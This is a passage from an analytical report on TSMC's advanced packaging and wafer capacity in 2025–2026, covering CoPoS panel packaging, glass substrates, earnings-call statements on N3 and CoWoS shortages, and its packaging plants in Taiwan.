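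TSMC has since made larger CoWoS-L packages with few failures, announcing in May 2026 a yield of more than 98% for its 5.5-reticle process. If such a package holds ten chips and every failure comes from attaching one of them, each attachment succeeds about 99.8% of the time. A 14-reticle package with 20 memory stacks and ten processor dies has 30 chips to attach. At the same success rate, about 94% of these packages would pass, and each failure would destroy three times as many chips. This estimate leaves out warpage, which would lower the yield.

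### Square packages on square panels

TSMC proposes to reduce the wasted area with CoPoS (chip on panel on substrate), its planned successor to CoWoS. The company has settled on square panels 310 millimetres on a side, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Accelerates CoPoS Development* (2026).

A panel of that size holds nine of the 90-millimetre packages in three rows of three, compared with four or five on a wafer. Its area is 36% larger than the wafer's, which explains less than half of the gain, and the rest comes from its shape. The panel holds sixteen 5.5-reticle packages, while the wafer holds seven to nine. At 14 reticles, the panel holds only four square packages but six rectangular ones measuring 100 by 120 millimetres, and a wafer would hold two of the rectangular ones.

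Commercial Times' sources were more optimistic, expecting the panel to raise the count from four to between nine and twelve, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Advanced Packaging CapEx Projected to Grow 24% CAGR in 2025–27* (2026). Nine matches the geometry above. Twelve would have to refer to a somewhat smaller design, since twelve 9.5-reticle packages would cover 97,800 square millimetres and the whole panel has only 96,100.

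The advantage is therefore greatest for the largest packages, and TSMC seems to agree. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, who follows TSMC's suppliers, expects the company to use CoPoS for packages above the 9.5-reticle class, according to ProPakistani's *TSMC's New Tech Could Improve Performance and Cut AI Chip Costs* (2026). When an analyst asked on the April 2026 earnings call how TSMC would build larger packages, Wei said that large CoWoS was still the main supply and that CoPoS was meant to add enough capacity "with a reasonable cost", according to TSMC's transcript.

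Zhang was less enthusiastic about panel packaging. He told Tom's Hardware that it was "an option on the table" and that CoWoS could grow to 14 reticles without it. His main reservation was about the equipment. CoWoS lines use lithography, etching and deposition tools that chipmakers developed for wafers over decades, and no equally precise tools exist for panels. CoPoS will therefore not match the wiring density of CoWoS at first. Zhang said the whole industry faced this limitation, and that panel processes would have to improve rapidly before they could offer something better. He agreed that CoWoS and CoPoS would probably coexist, with the choice depending on the product.

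Several Taiwanese display makers already produce simple packages for power-management and radio chips on panels as large as 620 by 750 millimetres, according to TrendForce. The wiring in these packages is far coarser than an AI accelerator requires, so they show that a factory can handle large panels but not that it can print fine interposers on them.

Warpage is also worse on a panel than on a wafer. A 310-millimetre panel measures 438 millimetres from corner to corner, so by the square rule above, its corners would bend about twice as far as the edge of a wafer. Samsung, which has used panel packaging for phone processors, appears to have had this problem. It is moving from panels of 600 by 600 millimetres to 415 by 510, which the Korean outlet The Bell interpreted as an attempt to reduce warpage, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Runs Dual-Track Evaluation on CoPoS Pilot Line*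 (2026). TSMC may have chosen a much smaller panel for the same reason. Even so, supply-chain sources told Commercial Times in April that warpage was among the biggest obstacles to mass production.

### What the glass is for

Glass can do three quite different jobs in a package, though news reports often describe CoPoS as a switch to glass. SEMIVISION (2026) warned in *The Next AI Packaging Bottleneck* that investors were confusing these jobs.

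The simplest use of glass is as a temporary carrier. TSMC would build the interposers on a flat sheet of glass and then remove it, so no glass ends up in the finished product. This does not require drilling through the glass, which is the hardest part of the other two uses. According to Kuo, CoPoS will start this way.

Glass could also replace the silicon or resin in the interposer. It is cheaper than silicon in large sheets, weakens signals little and can expand at a similar rate when heated. But glass does not conduct electricity, so the interposer needs thousands of copper-filled holes, called through-glass vias. No company was mass-producing such interposers in July 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *TGV still faces technical barriers; CoPoS commercialization not likely until 2030* (2026). Ibiden, a leading Japanese substrate maker, expects to overcome the technical barriers only by 2030.

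The third possibility is a glass core in the substrate, which would replace the stiff plastic-based middle layer and also needs through-glass vias. TSMC has tested this with Ibiden and the Taiwanese display maker Innolux, and 龙 reports the results in *从CoWoS到CoPoS，台积电玻璃基板验证突破封装性能瓶颈*. The test package measured 85 by 110 millimetres and had a five-reticle interposer and a glass core 0.8 millimetres thick. Compared with an ordinary substrate, it warped 16% less and its effective thermal expansion was 19% lower. Its layers did not peel apart. Electrical resistance in the power supply fell by 27%, and inductance, which slows the response to sudden changes in demand, fell by 42%.

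The 16% cut in warpage helps, but it is small compared with the planned growth in package size. If warpage rises in proportion to area, the cut would allow about 19% more area, enough to go from 5.5 reticles to about 6.5. TSMC would need other improvements to reach 9.5 or 14. The test also used interposers made on wafers, so it doesn't show how well the panel process works. TSMC said it still had to work on the thickness of the glass and the layout of large packages.

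Kuo nevertheless considers the glass core more important than the panel. According to KOCPC's summary of his analysis, *Ming-Chi Kuo explains TSMC’s CoPoS glass core carrier slide* (2026), panels only make packages cheaper, while very large packages may not work without a glass core. A glass substrate costs several times as much as an ordinary one, but Kuo argues that customers will pay because the substrate is a low single-digit percentage of an AI chip's cost, and packaging failures cost five to ten times as much as the substrate. Better power delivery would also let designers fit in more transistors or run the chip faster.

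That argument is economically plausible, but it depends on drilling the glass reliably. According to TrendForce, variations in the laser's energy make the holes uneven, drilling can leave microscopic cracks, and copper is hard to get into holes narrower than 10 micrometres. Some equipment makers now use a laser only to weaken the glass and then etch the holes chemically, which gives better control. TSMC declined to say how it makes its holes when asked at its June presentation in Japan.

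Kuo's timetable for the glass core is also early. He expects mass production between the last quarter of 2028 and the first quarter of 2029, while TrendForce expects commercial-scale production after 2030 and Ibiden plans for 2030. Kuo attributes Ibiden's later date to its usual caution, but Ibiden would have to make the substrates, so its date probably deserves more weight. Taiwan's CNA's *台積電攻CoPoS先進封裝 玻璃核心基板量產良率成關鍵* (2026) described the mass-production yield of glass-core substrates as the key to the effort.

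### The pilot line and the wait for volume

TSMC began delivering tools for a CoPoS pilot line in February 2026 and planned to complete it by June, according to Commercial Times. At the shareholders' meeting in early June, Wei said the line was in place and that mass production would follow in two to three years.

Reports disagree about where the pilot line is. In January, Commercial Times expected it at VisEra, a TSMC subsidiary that mainly makes optical parts for image sensors, with mass production later in Chiayi. In April, CNA wrote that the first pilot line might be in Chiayi. In June, Commercial Times placed a pilot line at Longtan, where TSMC was comparing one set of machines from large international suppliers with another from Taiwanese companies. A week later, *Global suppliers race accelerates* (Chen, 2026) cited supply-chain sources who said the first demonstration tools were at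 VisEra.

Most of these accounts are compatible if TSMC is using VisEra, and perhaps Longtan, for trials and keeping Chiayi for production. Kuo describes a similar division, with the first experimental line at VisEra and volume production in two later buildings at Chiayi. CNA's account doesn't fit, and it may have treated the pilot line and the production site as one.

The expected production date has also shifted. In late 2025, Chen and Chen described 2029 as an acceleration in *TSMC accelerates CoPoS mass production to 2029, Taiwan suppliers win first orders*. By January 2026, Commercial Times was reporting the end of 2028, possibly sooner, and in June TrendForce expected pilot production in 2027 and mass production in the second half of 2028. Taiwan's industry doubted a Korean report that TSMC could start mass production as early as 2027, according to TechNews' *韓媒曝台積電 PLP 最快 2027 年量產，台灣業界質疑時程太早，仍以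 CoPoS 為首要重點* (2026).

Wei's two to three years would mean between mid-2028 and mid-2029. Tom's Hardware considers even that optimistic because nobody yet knows how the new tools will perform in production. It expects the first CoPoS products in 2029 or 2030 and meaningful volumes in the first half of the 2030s. DIGITIMES' date of 2030 or later applies to CoPoS with glass interposers, so it conflicts less than it seems to. A first version that uses glass only as a carrier could arrive sooner.

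By September 2026, TrendForce expected CoWoS-L to remain the mainstream package for AI chips through 2028, according to research carried by I-Connect007. TSMC's 14-reticle package is due in 2028. Unless CoPoS arrives at the early end of the forecasts, TSMC will have to make the first of these packages on round wafers, with only two or three per wafer.

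## The April 2026 earnings call: wafers and packaging both short

When TSMC presented its first-quarter results on 16 April 2026, the longest passage in C.C. Wei's prepared remarks explained how the company would make more N3 wafers. Packaging came up only in the questions afterwards. Wei called both the front end and CoWoS very tight, whereas in July 2023 he had told analysts that the front end was no problem and that the shortage was in CoWoS.

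### Results from full fabs

TSMC (2026) announced that revenue rose 40.6% from a year earlier to $35.9 billion. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose to 66.2% from 62.3% in the previous quarter. Wendell Huang, the finance chief, attributed the increase in margin to lower costs, busier fabs and a better exchange rate. TSMC now expected revenue to grow more than 30% in 2026, up from its January forecast of close to 30%. It also expected to spend near the top of its $52 billion to $56 billion investment budget, after spending $40.9 billion in 2025.

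| Quarter | Revenue | Gross margin | N3, share of wafer revenue | N5 family, share of wafer revenue | High-performance computing, share of revenue | Phones, share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $33.1 billion | 59.5% | 23% | 37% | 57% | 30% |
| Q4 2025 | $33.7 billion | 62.3% | 28% | 35% | 55% | 32% |
| Q1 2026 | $35.9 billion | 66.2% | 25% | 36% | 61% | 26% |
| Q2 2026 | $40.2 billion | 67.7% | 30% | 33% | 66% | 22% |
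| Q3 2026 | $46.7 billion | 66.4% | 33% | 28% | 68% | 21% |

TSMC's high-performance computing category includes AI accelerators, server processors and networking chips. Its revenue rose from about $19 billion in the third quarter of 2025, based on the shares in TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), to about $32 billion a year later. Phone chip revenue stayed at just under $10 billion. N3 revenue roughly doubled over the same year, although none of the new N3 fabs that TSMC announced in 2026 had opened. N5 revenue rose only about 7%, partly because TSMC was converting N5 tools to make N3 wafers.

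The growth forecast for 2026 kept rising, to slightly above 40% in July and about 44% in October. The larger investment budget explains almost none of this, because Wei said on the January call that the year's spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027 (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). The extra revenue came from fabs that TSMC had already built, including its new N2 fabs in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. An analyst estimated in January that TSMC's average wafer price had risen about 20% a year for two years, partly because customers were moving to newer nodes. Huang said the benefit from pricing had only just covered cost inflation, and that higher profits came from full fabs and better productivity.

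### Packaging's share of revenue and spending

Advanced packaging brought in about 8% of TSMC's revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025, and Huang expected a low-teens percentage in 2026. TSMC corrected the 2025 and 2026 figures in its transcript after the January call. The corrected transcript is more reliable than CNA's April report, which gave about 8% for 2025 and more than 10% for 2026. CNA may have used the figures Huang gave live, or attached the right percentages to the wrong years.

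Packaging brought in about $7 billion in 2024, or 8% of TSMC's revenue. If the company's revenue grows by 44% in 2026 and packaging reaches 12% to 14% of it, packaging would bring in $21 billion to $25 billion, around three times as much as in 2024. The rest of TSMC's revenue would grow by about 85% over the same two years.

TSMC doesn't publish what it spends on packaging alone. It set aside 10% to 20% of its 2026 budget for a group that covers advanced packaging, testing, mask-making and "others". At the top of April's range, that is $5.6 billion to $11.2 billion. Huang said the share had previously been 10% or less, which would have been at most $3 billion in 2024. Even 20% is small beside the 70% to 80% for advanced process nodes, but a packaging plant costs a fraction of what a fab does.

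In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Goldman Sachs analyst Evelyn Yu asked how much of the group's budget goes to packaging. Wei declined to say. He said TSMC moves money to whichever tools are limiting production, and that "sometimes it's in the frontend, sometimes it's in the backend". Test machines had also run short because some customers' chips needed more testing. The range is therefore wide partly because TSMC doesn't know in advance where the next shortage will be.

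### "Fully booked" and "very tight also"

On the April call, Laura Chen of Citigroup asked how TSMC planned packaging together with outside contractors. Wei replied that "our advanced packaging capacity is very tight also" and said TSMC was working with the contractors and trying hard to increase its own capacity. Some press coverage of the call described TSMC's packaging capacity as "fully booked", but that phrase doesn't appear in the transcript.

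"Fully booked" is a stronger and more specific claim, because it means TSMC had no packaging left to sell for some period. Wei did not mention the order book. His "also" referred back to wafers, the main subject of the call until then. CNA's own English-language report, Focus Taiwan's *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan* (2026), led with N3 and covered the work with packaging contractors in one sentence.

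Earlier in the call, JPMorgan's Gokul Hariharan had said that TSMC's customers were telling everybody that wafers remained "the biggest constraint". Jeff Su, TSMC's head of investor relations, restated this as customers needing "more chip supply". Wei did not say whether wafers were the biggest constraint. He said that TSMC was speeding up work on its cleanrooms and its tool purchases, but that a fab takes years to build and he expected supply to stay very tight. When Hariharan concluded that 2027 would also be very tight, Wei did not correct him.

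Customers may also use "wafers" loosely for everything they buy from TSMC. The remark is still useful evidence, because in 2023 both TSMC and its customers talked about packaging.

### How N3 became scarce

Historically, TSMC stopped adding capacity to a node once it reached the planned size, and used new buildings for the next node. In October 2025, Wei said that for everything related to AI, "frontend and backend capacity is very tight", but he was still following this practice. When Laura Chen asked whether N3 needed new capacity, he answered that TSMC would put N2 in its new buildings and support N3 by making better use of its N5 and N3 lines.

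Demand then outgrew the plan. In October, TSMC still expected its revenue from AI accelerators to grow by about 45% a year, or slightly more, between 2024 and 2029. In January it raised the forecast to the mid-to-high 50s in percent a year. Over five years, revenue would grow slightly more than sixfold at the first rate and about ninefold at the second. AI accelerators already made up a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025, compared with 6% for AI server processors in mid-2023.

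For several months before the January call, Wei asked cloud companies whether their demand was real, and they told him that silicon from TSMC was their bottleneck. Later in the call, a Goldman Sachs analyst asked how many gigawatts of data centres TSMC's chips could fill. Wei, comparing wafers with electricity, replied that "the bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply". His remark supports the view that chips were scarcer than power, but it is little evidence of whether wafers were scarcer than packaging.

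In April, TSMC abandoned its usual practice and announced three more N3 fabs. It added a fourth in October, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese translation of that month's call.

| N3 fab | Start of volume production, April plan | Start of volume production, October plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Second half of 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 |
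| Tainan, additional fab | Not yet announced | First half of 2028 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 2028 | 2028 |

Two of the three fabs in the April plan were existing projects. TSMC had finished the Arizona building by January, and it had started construction in Kumamoto without settling on a node. The first Tainan fab is due to start production about a year after the announcement, but Wei says a fab takes two to three years to build, so TSMC probably started work on it earlier or had intended the space for another node.

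Until these fabs open, TSMC has to get more N3 wafers from its existing fabs. It is converting N5 tools to N3, raising productivity and sharing some work between its N7, N5 and N3 lines. Converting these tools reduces the supply of N5 wafers, which some AI chips still use.

### How much N3 output accelerators could take

In 2023, AI accelerators needed such a small share of advanced wafers that their designers could outbid other buyers. By early 2026, outbidding them was much harder. The table repeats the earlier H100 calculation with 2026 figures and the same assumptions of 28 large dies per CoWoS wafer and 39 good dies per processor wafer.

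| | Around the end of 2023 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Node | N5 family | N3 |
| Output of that node, wafers a month | 116,000 | 104,000 to 130,000 |
| CoWoS capacity, wafers a month | 13,000 to 16,000 | 63,000 to 72,000 |
| Processor wafers needed to fill the CoWoS lines | 9,000 to 11,500 | 45,000 to 52,000 |
| Share of the node's output | 8% to 10% | 35% to 50% |

The 2026 figures are rough. The N3 output is calculated from TSMC's first-quarter revenue and an assumed price of $20,000 to $25,000 per wafer. The CoWoS capacity is based on industry estimates for the end of 2024 plus one year of 80% growth, the rate TSMC gives for CoWoS and SoIC together. N3 revenue then grew so quickly that the same method gives a share of about 30% to 40% for the third quarter.

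Accelerators actually used less N3 than this in early 2026, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips and some others were made on N5-family wafers. But AI data centres also need N3 wafers for other chips. TSMC lists the base dies of HBM stacks among the products made on N3, so a shortage of N3 wafers could limit the supply of memory too. Wei said in July that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, were increasing demand for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in servers. CPUs compete with accelerators for the newest nodes but don't need HBM beside them, so they increase demand for wafers much more than demand for CoWoS. TSMC was working with customers to balance wafer supply among CPUs, graphics processors and other accelerators.

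Phone makers still buy many advanced wafers, and in principle AI companies could outbid them, but TSMC limits how far this can go. Wei said in April that the company did not "play favorites" among customers, and in July that it would not suddenly raise prices fourfold or fivefold because its customers could not survive. Rising memory prices had weakened demand for cheaper phones and PCs, which might have freed some capacity, but most of TSMC's phone business is in expensive models. Its phone revenue barely changed between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026.

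In April, Bank of America's Haas Liu called N3 "in severe undersupply". On the July call, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said he and his colleagues assumed that demand for N3 and newer nodes was 30% to 50% higher than TSMC could supply, and asked whether the true gap was much larger. Wei gave no number but said the gap was "very big".

Some of that demand may not be real. Wei said that each customer tried to tell him the truth about its needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Rivals may each be planning to win the same market share, so their combined forecasts would exceed the market. TSMC therefore checks the construction of AI data centres, down to their racks, to make sure its chips won't sit in storage.

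### Packaging in July: a limit on customers' growth

Wei's clearest statement about packaging in 2026 came in July, when an analyst asked about competition from Intel's packaging process. Wei replied that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" and that he welcomed other suppliers because they would help TSMC sell more wafers. Asked again later in the call, he said the back end was "still in shortage mode" and that "the gap is bigger", without saying what he was comparing it with.

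The point about selling more wafers is stronger evidence of a packaging shortage than the word "tight". If TSMC had no wafers to spare, customers that found packaging elsewhere would have no extra dies to package, and TSMC would sell no more wafers. Wei's argument works only if packaging limits at least some customers, now or by the time rival capacity becomes available. He had a reason to stress the shortage, since it made competition from Intel sound harmless. But reassuring investors this way was awkward, because it meant admitting that TSMC was holding back its own customers.

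The same transcript also mentions the "very big" gap in N3 and newer nodes, so it doesn't show which shortage was worse. The tighter limit could differ by customer. A company with chips on N5-family wafers could have enough dies but too little CoWoS capacity, while another with a new N3 design might have the opposite problem. TSMC doesn't publish how it divides wafer or packaging capacity among customers, so it is unknown how many face each shortage.

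Epoch AI estimates that the four big American chip designers left some CoWoS capacity unused for most of 2025, which suggests that packaging had loosened before it tightened again. In October 2025, however, Wei described packaging as very tight. Either other customers used some of the remaining capacity, some of it was unsuitable for the big designers' products, or Epoch AI overestimated total capacity.

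### Memory prices and memory supply

The best evidence that HBM is the tightest limit also comes from 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' share of the world's HBM overtook their share of CoWoS capacity that year.

The evidence for 2026 is less direct. On the July call, Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. TSMC's was 67.7%, even though it dominates advanced chipmaking. A memory maker with two large competitors can earn such a margin only when customers badly need more than the industry can produce. But the figure covers the company's whole business, including ordinary memory, which was also expensive. On every call in 2026, TSMC mentioned rising component prices as a risk to phone and PC sales.

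TSMC's statements are also less useful as evidence here, because the company benefits when investors believe that its products are the scarce ones. When Sanders asked about the size of the N3 gap, Wei began to say that it was bigger than something, then stopped and said he did not want to comment on memory. He may have been about to call the wafer shortage the worse of the two, but the unfinished sentence is only weak evidence of that.

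In October, Laura Chen asked how TSMC accounted for other possible limits on AI growth, including power, financing, HBM, packaging and the insulating film in chip substrates. She said lasers for data-centre networks were also in short supply. Her question shows that investors were now looking for more than one bottleneck.

### Why the limit moves

An accelerator needs processor dies, packaging and memory in fixed proportions. Output therefore depends on whichever runs out first:

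accelerators = smallest of (processor dies ÷ dies per package), (packages the CoWoS lines can make), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per package)

Expanding the capacity in shortest supply increases AI chip output only until something else becomes the bottleneck. In 2023, packaging was so far behind that TSMC could expand it for two years before wafer supply became a serious problem.

TSMC could also expand packaging faster than wafer capacity, because a fab takes three to five years to build and bring to full output, while a packaging plant takes about two to three. In January, Brett Simpson of Arete Research asked whether the record budget would bring supply and demand into balance in 2027. Wei said TSMC was looking to 2028 and 2029 for the gap to narrow, and would concentrate until then on getting more output from existing fabs.

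The planned growth rates show the same difference. TSMC expected CoWoS and SoIC capacity to grow by more than 80% a year through 2027. On the July call, Yu cited a chart from TSMC's spring technology symposium that showed combined N3 and N5 capacity growing by 25% a year between 2022 and 2027. Over three years, 80% annual growth multiplies capacity almost sixfold, while 25% about doubles it. The chart also showed N2 capacity growing by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. Wei said the numbers were now bigger but did not give new ones.

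Unless packages or demand change, those rates will make wafers the tighter limit over time. Packaging could become the tighter limit again for two reasons. New N3 and N2 fabs will open in large steps from 2027 onwards, and their dies will need packages. Interposers are also getting larger, so each CoWoS wafer yields fewer packages.

Wei's statements fit this pattern. He named packaging as the constraint in 2023, both wafers and packaging in October 2025, wafers in January 2026, both again in April, and packaging as a limit on customers in July. His answers vary partly because he tends to describe whatever an analyst asks about as tight. But while he said in 2023 that TSMC had wafer capacity to spare, from October 2025 onwards he never said that about either wafers or packaging.

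For accelerators on N3, wafer supply was probably harder to expand than packaging in 2026. TSMC could send packaging work to contractors and add new lines within a year or so, while its first additional N3 fab would not start production until 2027. Focus Taiwan reported in April that TSMC would not outsource wafer production to other chipmakers. The companies don't disclose the yields, allocations and HBM deliveries needed to determine whether wafer supply also limited output the most in any given quarter.

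### October 2026: still adding wafers

In July, TSMC raised its investment budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion. Wei said the main reason was rising demand and the second was more expensive tools, so capacity will grow by less than the increase in spending implies. The share of the budget for packaging, testing, mask-making and other items stayed at 10% to 20%.

TSMC kept the same budget in October, when it reported revenue of $46.7 billion and a record quarterly profit. Gross margin slipped to 66.4% because TSMC was shipping more N2 chips, which are less profitable at first, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). TSMC forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion. Analysts' average forecast for its 2027 investment budget was $75 billion, 张 reported, citing Bloomberg. Goldman Sachs expected $85 billion and UBS $90 billion.

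Wei's prepared remarks in October again focused on wafers. He mentioned the additional N3 fab in Tainan and said he expected annual capacity for the N2 family to more than double in 2027. He also said TSMC's own teams had checked construction and power at American data centres, with good findings. Huang acknowledged that equipment was in tight supply, whereas in July he had said that TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans.

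TSMC was also talking to Terafab, Elon Musk's chip factory project, about using some of its capacity. When asked about Terafab in April, Wei said there were no shortcuts in chipmaking. By October he was open to several forms of cooperation, provided that TSMC ran the factory. TSMC is less strict about packaging, which it lets contractors do in their own plants. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who thought the main message of the call was TSMC's growing willingness to use its bargaining power, which they attributed to its lead in advanced processes and its manufacturing scale.

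Wei said TSMC was mass-producing five-reticle packages with very good yields and that he believed no other company could do so. He counted nearly 20 TSMC factories under construction worldwide, and the company planned to build 13 front-end and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years.

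## The seven Taiwan plants in the CNA report

Six of the seven packaging plants in CNA's April 2026 report were already packaging chips, and the seventh, a new plant in Chiayi, began mass production that June. TSMC's capacity gains therefore depend on the equipment and buildings it adds at each site, and these additions vary widely.

### Where CNA got its information

CNA published the report no later than 13 April, three days before TSMC's earnings call. TrendForce relayed much of it in English that day, along with material from two Taiwanese business newspapers, Commercial Times and Economic Daily News. The headline numbers reached English readers through Zuhair's *TSMC Is Now Pushing to Solve One of the Biggest Constraints*. In that account, CNA reported that TSMC would equip seven fabs in Taiwan with CoWoS, WMCM and SoIC, and that output would rise from 1.3 million wafers to as many as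 2 million by 2027.

Much of the detail came from sources outside TSMC. TrendForce attributes the account of the plants' roles to "institutional analysis", which in Taiwanese business news usually means research by banks, brokers and fund managers. It attributes the timetable for the American plants to institutions and the supply chain. Equipment makers know which machines TSMC has ordered and where to deliver them, so such sources can be reliable about what TSMC will install in a building within the next year. They know less about what TSMC will do with the building three years later, and TSMC can change its plans.

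At least one detail looks wrong. In TrendForce's summary, the Taichung packaging plant will handle 2-nanometre chips from Fab 25, a new wafer fab in the same city, but TSMC describes the fab it has begun building in Taichung as a 1.4-nanometre one. Brown (2026) reported in *TSMC Symposium* that Bor-Zen Tien, a vice president, spoke at the company's technology symposium in May. Tien listed the N2 fabs as those in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung and said Fab 25 would begin mass production in 2028. TSMC's 1.4-nanometre process, A14, is due the same year. The analysts may have used "2-nanometre" loosely for N2 and everything after it, or relied on an older plan. Either way, the Taichung plant can't package many chips from Fab 25 before 2028.

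TSMC has confirmed other parts of CNA's report. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2024) lists AP1, AP2, AP3 and AP6 among the company's sites, and TSMC later wrote that it had expanded packaging capacity in Chiayi and Tainan during 2025. CNA's breakdown of the investment budget repeats what TSMC told investors in January. According to TSMC's transcript of the April call, Wei said the company would close two old fabs and use the space for "leading-edge applications". That partly supports CNA's report about converting 8-inch fabs, though the phrase could cover more than packaging.

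The totals of 1.3 million and 2 million wafers have weaker support. Zuhair cites only CNA for them, and TSMC publicly reports growth rates for its packaging capacity, not wafer counts.

### Plant by plant

TrendForce's summary covers five of the seven plants: Hsinchu, Longtan, Taichung, Zhunan and Chiayi. The other two are almost certainly AP2 and AP8, both in Tainan. *台積電先進封裝廠5地開花 傳二林設廠未獲證實* (2026), a June CNA story republished by the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網, lists five places where TSMC already had packaging plants (Longtan, Hsinchu, Zhunan, Taichung and Tainan) and a sixth, Chiayi, where it was building one. With two plants in Tainan and one in each of the other places, the total is seven. The plant numbers go up to eight because the usual list has no AP4.

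| Plant | Place | Reported processes and main use | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP1 | Hsinchu | Packaging for N2-generation chips from Hsinchu and Taichung | Working |
| AP2 | Tainan | No role given in the English summaries | Working |
| AP3 | Longtan, Taoyuan | InFO and WMCM, mainly for Apple's processors | Working; TSMC is upgrading InFO equipment for WMCM |
| AP5 | Taichung | CoWoS since the 2023 shortage; later, chips from Fab 25 | Working |
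| AP6 | Zhunan, Miaoli | SoIC, InFO, CoWoS and testing | Working since 2023 |
| AP7 | Chiayi | WMCM and SoIC, later CoPoS | Mass production since June 2026; more buildings to come |
| AP8 | Tainan | CoWoS | Open since April 2025; second plant planned |

The roles in the table come mostly from analysts and suppliers. AP6 is an exception, since TSMC itself described the mix of processes there when it opened the plant.

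Zuhair expects a large portion of the seven plants to serve AI, because data centres generate much more demand than phones. That seems right for AP8. TSMC opened the plant on 2 April 2025 in a factory it had bought from the display maker Innolux, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan chip giant expands CoWoS capacity with AP8 facility* (2025). In January 2026 supply-chain sources said TSMC would add a second plant there and use both for CoWoS, according to TMTPost's *TSMC to Raise CoWoS Capacity Targets for 2026–2027* (2026). The reason was a wave of urgent orders, with Google and other companies that design their own AI chips competing with Nvidia for capacity.

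Longtan, by contrast, mainly makes InFO and WMCM packages, which go into phones. TrendForce reports that TSMC is expanding WMCM capacity by upgrading the InFO machines at Longtan and building a new line in Chiayi. Institutional investors estimated that this capacity would reach about 60,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and more than 120,000 in 2027. If they are right, a considerable part of TSMC's new packaging capacity has no direct use for AI accelerators.

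### Chiayi: from sugarcane to packaging

The Chiayi plant will be TSMC's largest packaging and testing site. It stands on former sugarcane fields in Taibao, a town of about 40,000 people in south-west Taiwan (Qin and Yang, 2026, *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*, Dow Jones).

Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Wen-tsan, announced the project in March 2024. According to the Taipei Times (2024), Cheng said TSMC would build two plants and start building the first, for CoWoS, in May. He expected construction to finish in 2026 and create 3,000 jobs. The newspaper had reported a day earlier that the county government expected TSMC to complete both plants, on 12 hectares, by the end of 2026 and begin mass production by 2028.

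In June 2024 builders uncovered suspected archaeological remains at the Plant 1 site, and work there stopped while archaeologists examined them. TSMC went ahead with Plant 2. By January 2026 TrendForce was reporting that Plant 2 would start production that year and Plant 1 in 2027.

Mass production began in June 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park* (2026). That was about two years after work on the site began and well ahead of the county's date of 2028. Chang and LaMattina's television report from January, *Chiayi Plant To Be TSMC's Largest Packaging and Testing Facility*, still gave 2028 for the start of operations. That date may have come from the original schedule or referred to the site as a whole.

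Accounts also differ on how many buildings were producing by July. Focus Taiwan, CNA's English-language service, reported that both had started. CNA's Chinese version, *嘉科二期台積電再設3座廠 打造全球先進封裝重鎮* (2026), uses a phrase that could mean one plant or two, because Chinese nouns usually don't mark the plural. Qin and Yang reported that one was in mass production and the other was preparing to start. Probably only one was producing, since their version matches the January schedule.

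That building probably packages phone chips. In December 2025, TrendForce relayed a plan for eight buildings at AP7, with SoIC in the first and third, WMCM for Apple in the second, and CoPoS in the fourth from around the end of 2028. The second building started first. The timing also fits, because Tien said in May that products with N2 chips would reach consumers later in 2026, and phone processors for an autumn launch need packaging by the summer.

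In 2024, by contrast, Cheng presented Chiayi as an answer to the CoWoS shortage, and Qin and Yang described the town as a hub for breaking the AI chip bottleneck. Chiayi can still help AI customers indirectly if moving phone work there frees space for CoWoS elsewhere. TSMC may also have changed the plan after December. TMTPost reported in January that the company was re-evaluating its packaging expansion to get more CoWoS capacity.

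### Two more plants in Chiayi, or three?

On 12 July 2026 officials broke ground on the second phase of the Chiayi science park. In reports about the site, the park's Phase I and Phase II are areas of land, while the phases of AP7 are individual buildings. Phase I holds the first two buildings, and TrendForce reported in January that Phase II had room for about six more, for a total that matches the eight in the December plan.

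CNA reported in both Chinese and English that TSMC would build three plants in Phase II, citing Wu Cheng-wen, head of the National Science and Technology Council. The Reuters account, published by AsiaOne as *TSMC to add 2 advanced chip packaging plants in Chiayi* (2026), reported two, citing the science and technology minister, who is the same person. Qin and Yang also reported two, citing government officials. TSMC did not immediately respond to their request for comment.

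Neither number is clearly right. CNA had the advantage of working in the language of the ceremony, and its English article, updated that afternoon, still gave the number as three. Two international news agencies gave it as two, though both may have relied on the same official statement. Two would match the December plan, which assigned processes to four of the eight buildings. Three may include a building that TSMC has reserved but not yet scheduled. The total Wei gave investors four days later, 13 front-end and packaging plants across Taiwan, doesn't settle the matter.

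A plant begun in July 2026 would make no difference to the supply of AI chips in 2026 and 2027, because TSMC's packaging plants have recently taken between two and a quarter and three years from the start of construction to full output. It would reach full output between late 2028 and mid-2029, about when the industry expects volume production of CoPoS. The 90-hectare site also needs wastewater plants and reservoirs, and the county expects to complete the site's infrastructure only by 2031. Land is less of a problem, since the first two plants took up 12 hectares between them and six more of the same size would need 36.

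### What the 2 million wafers count

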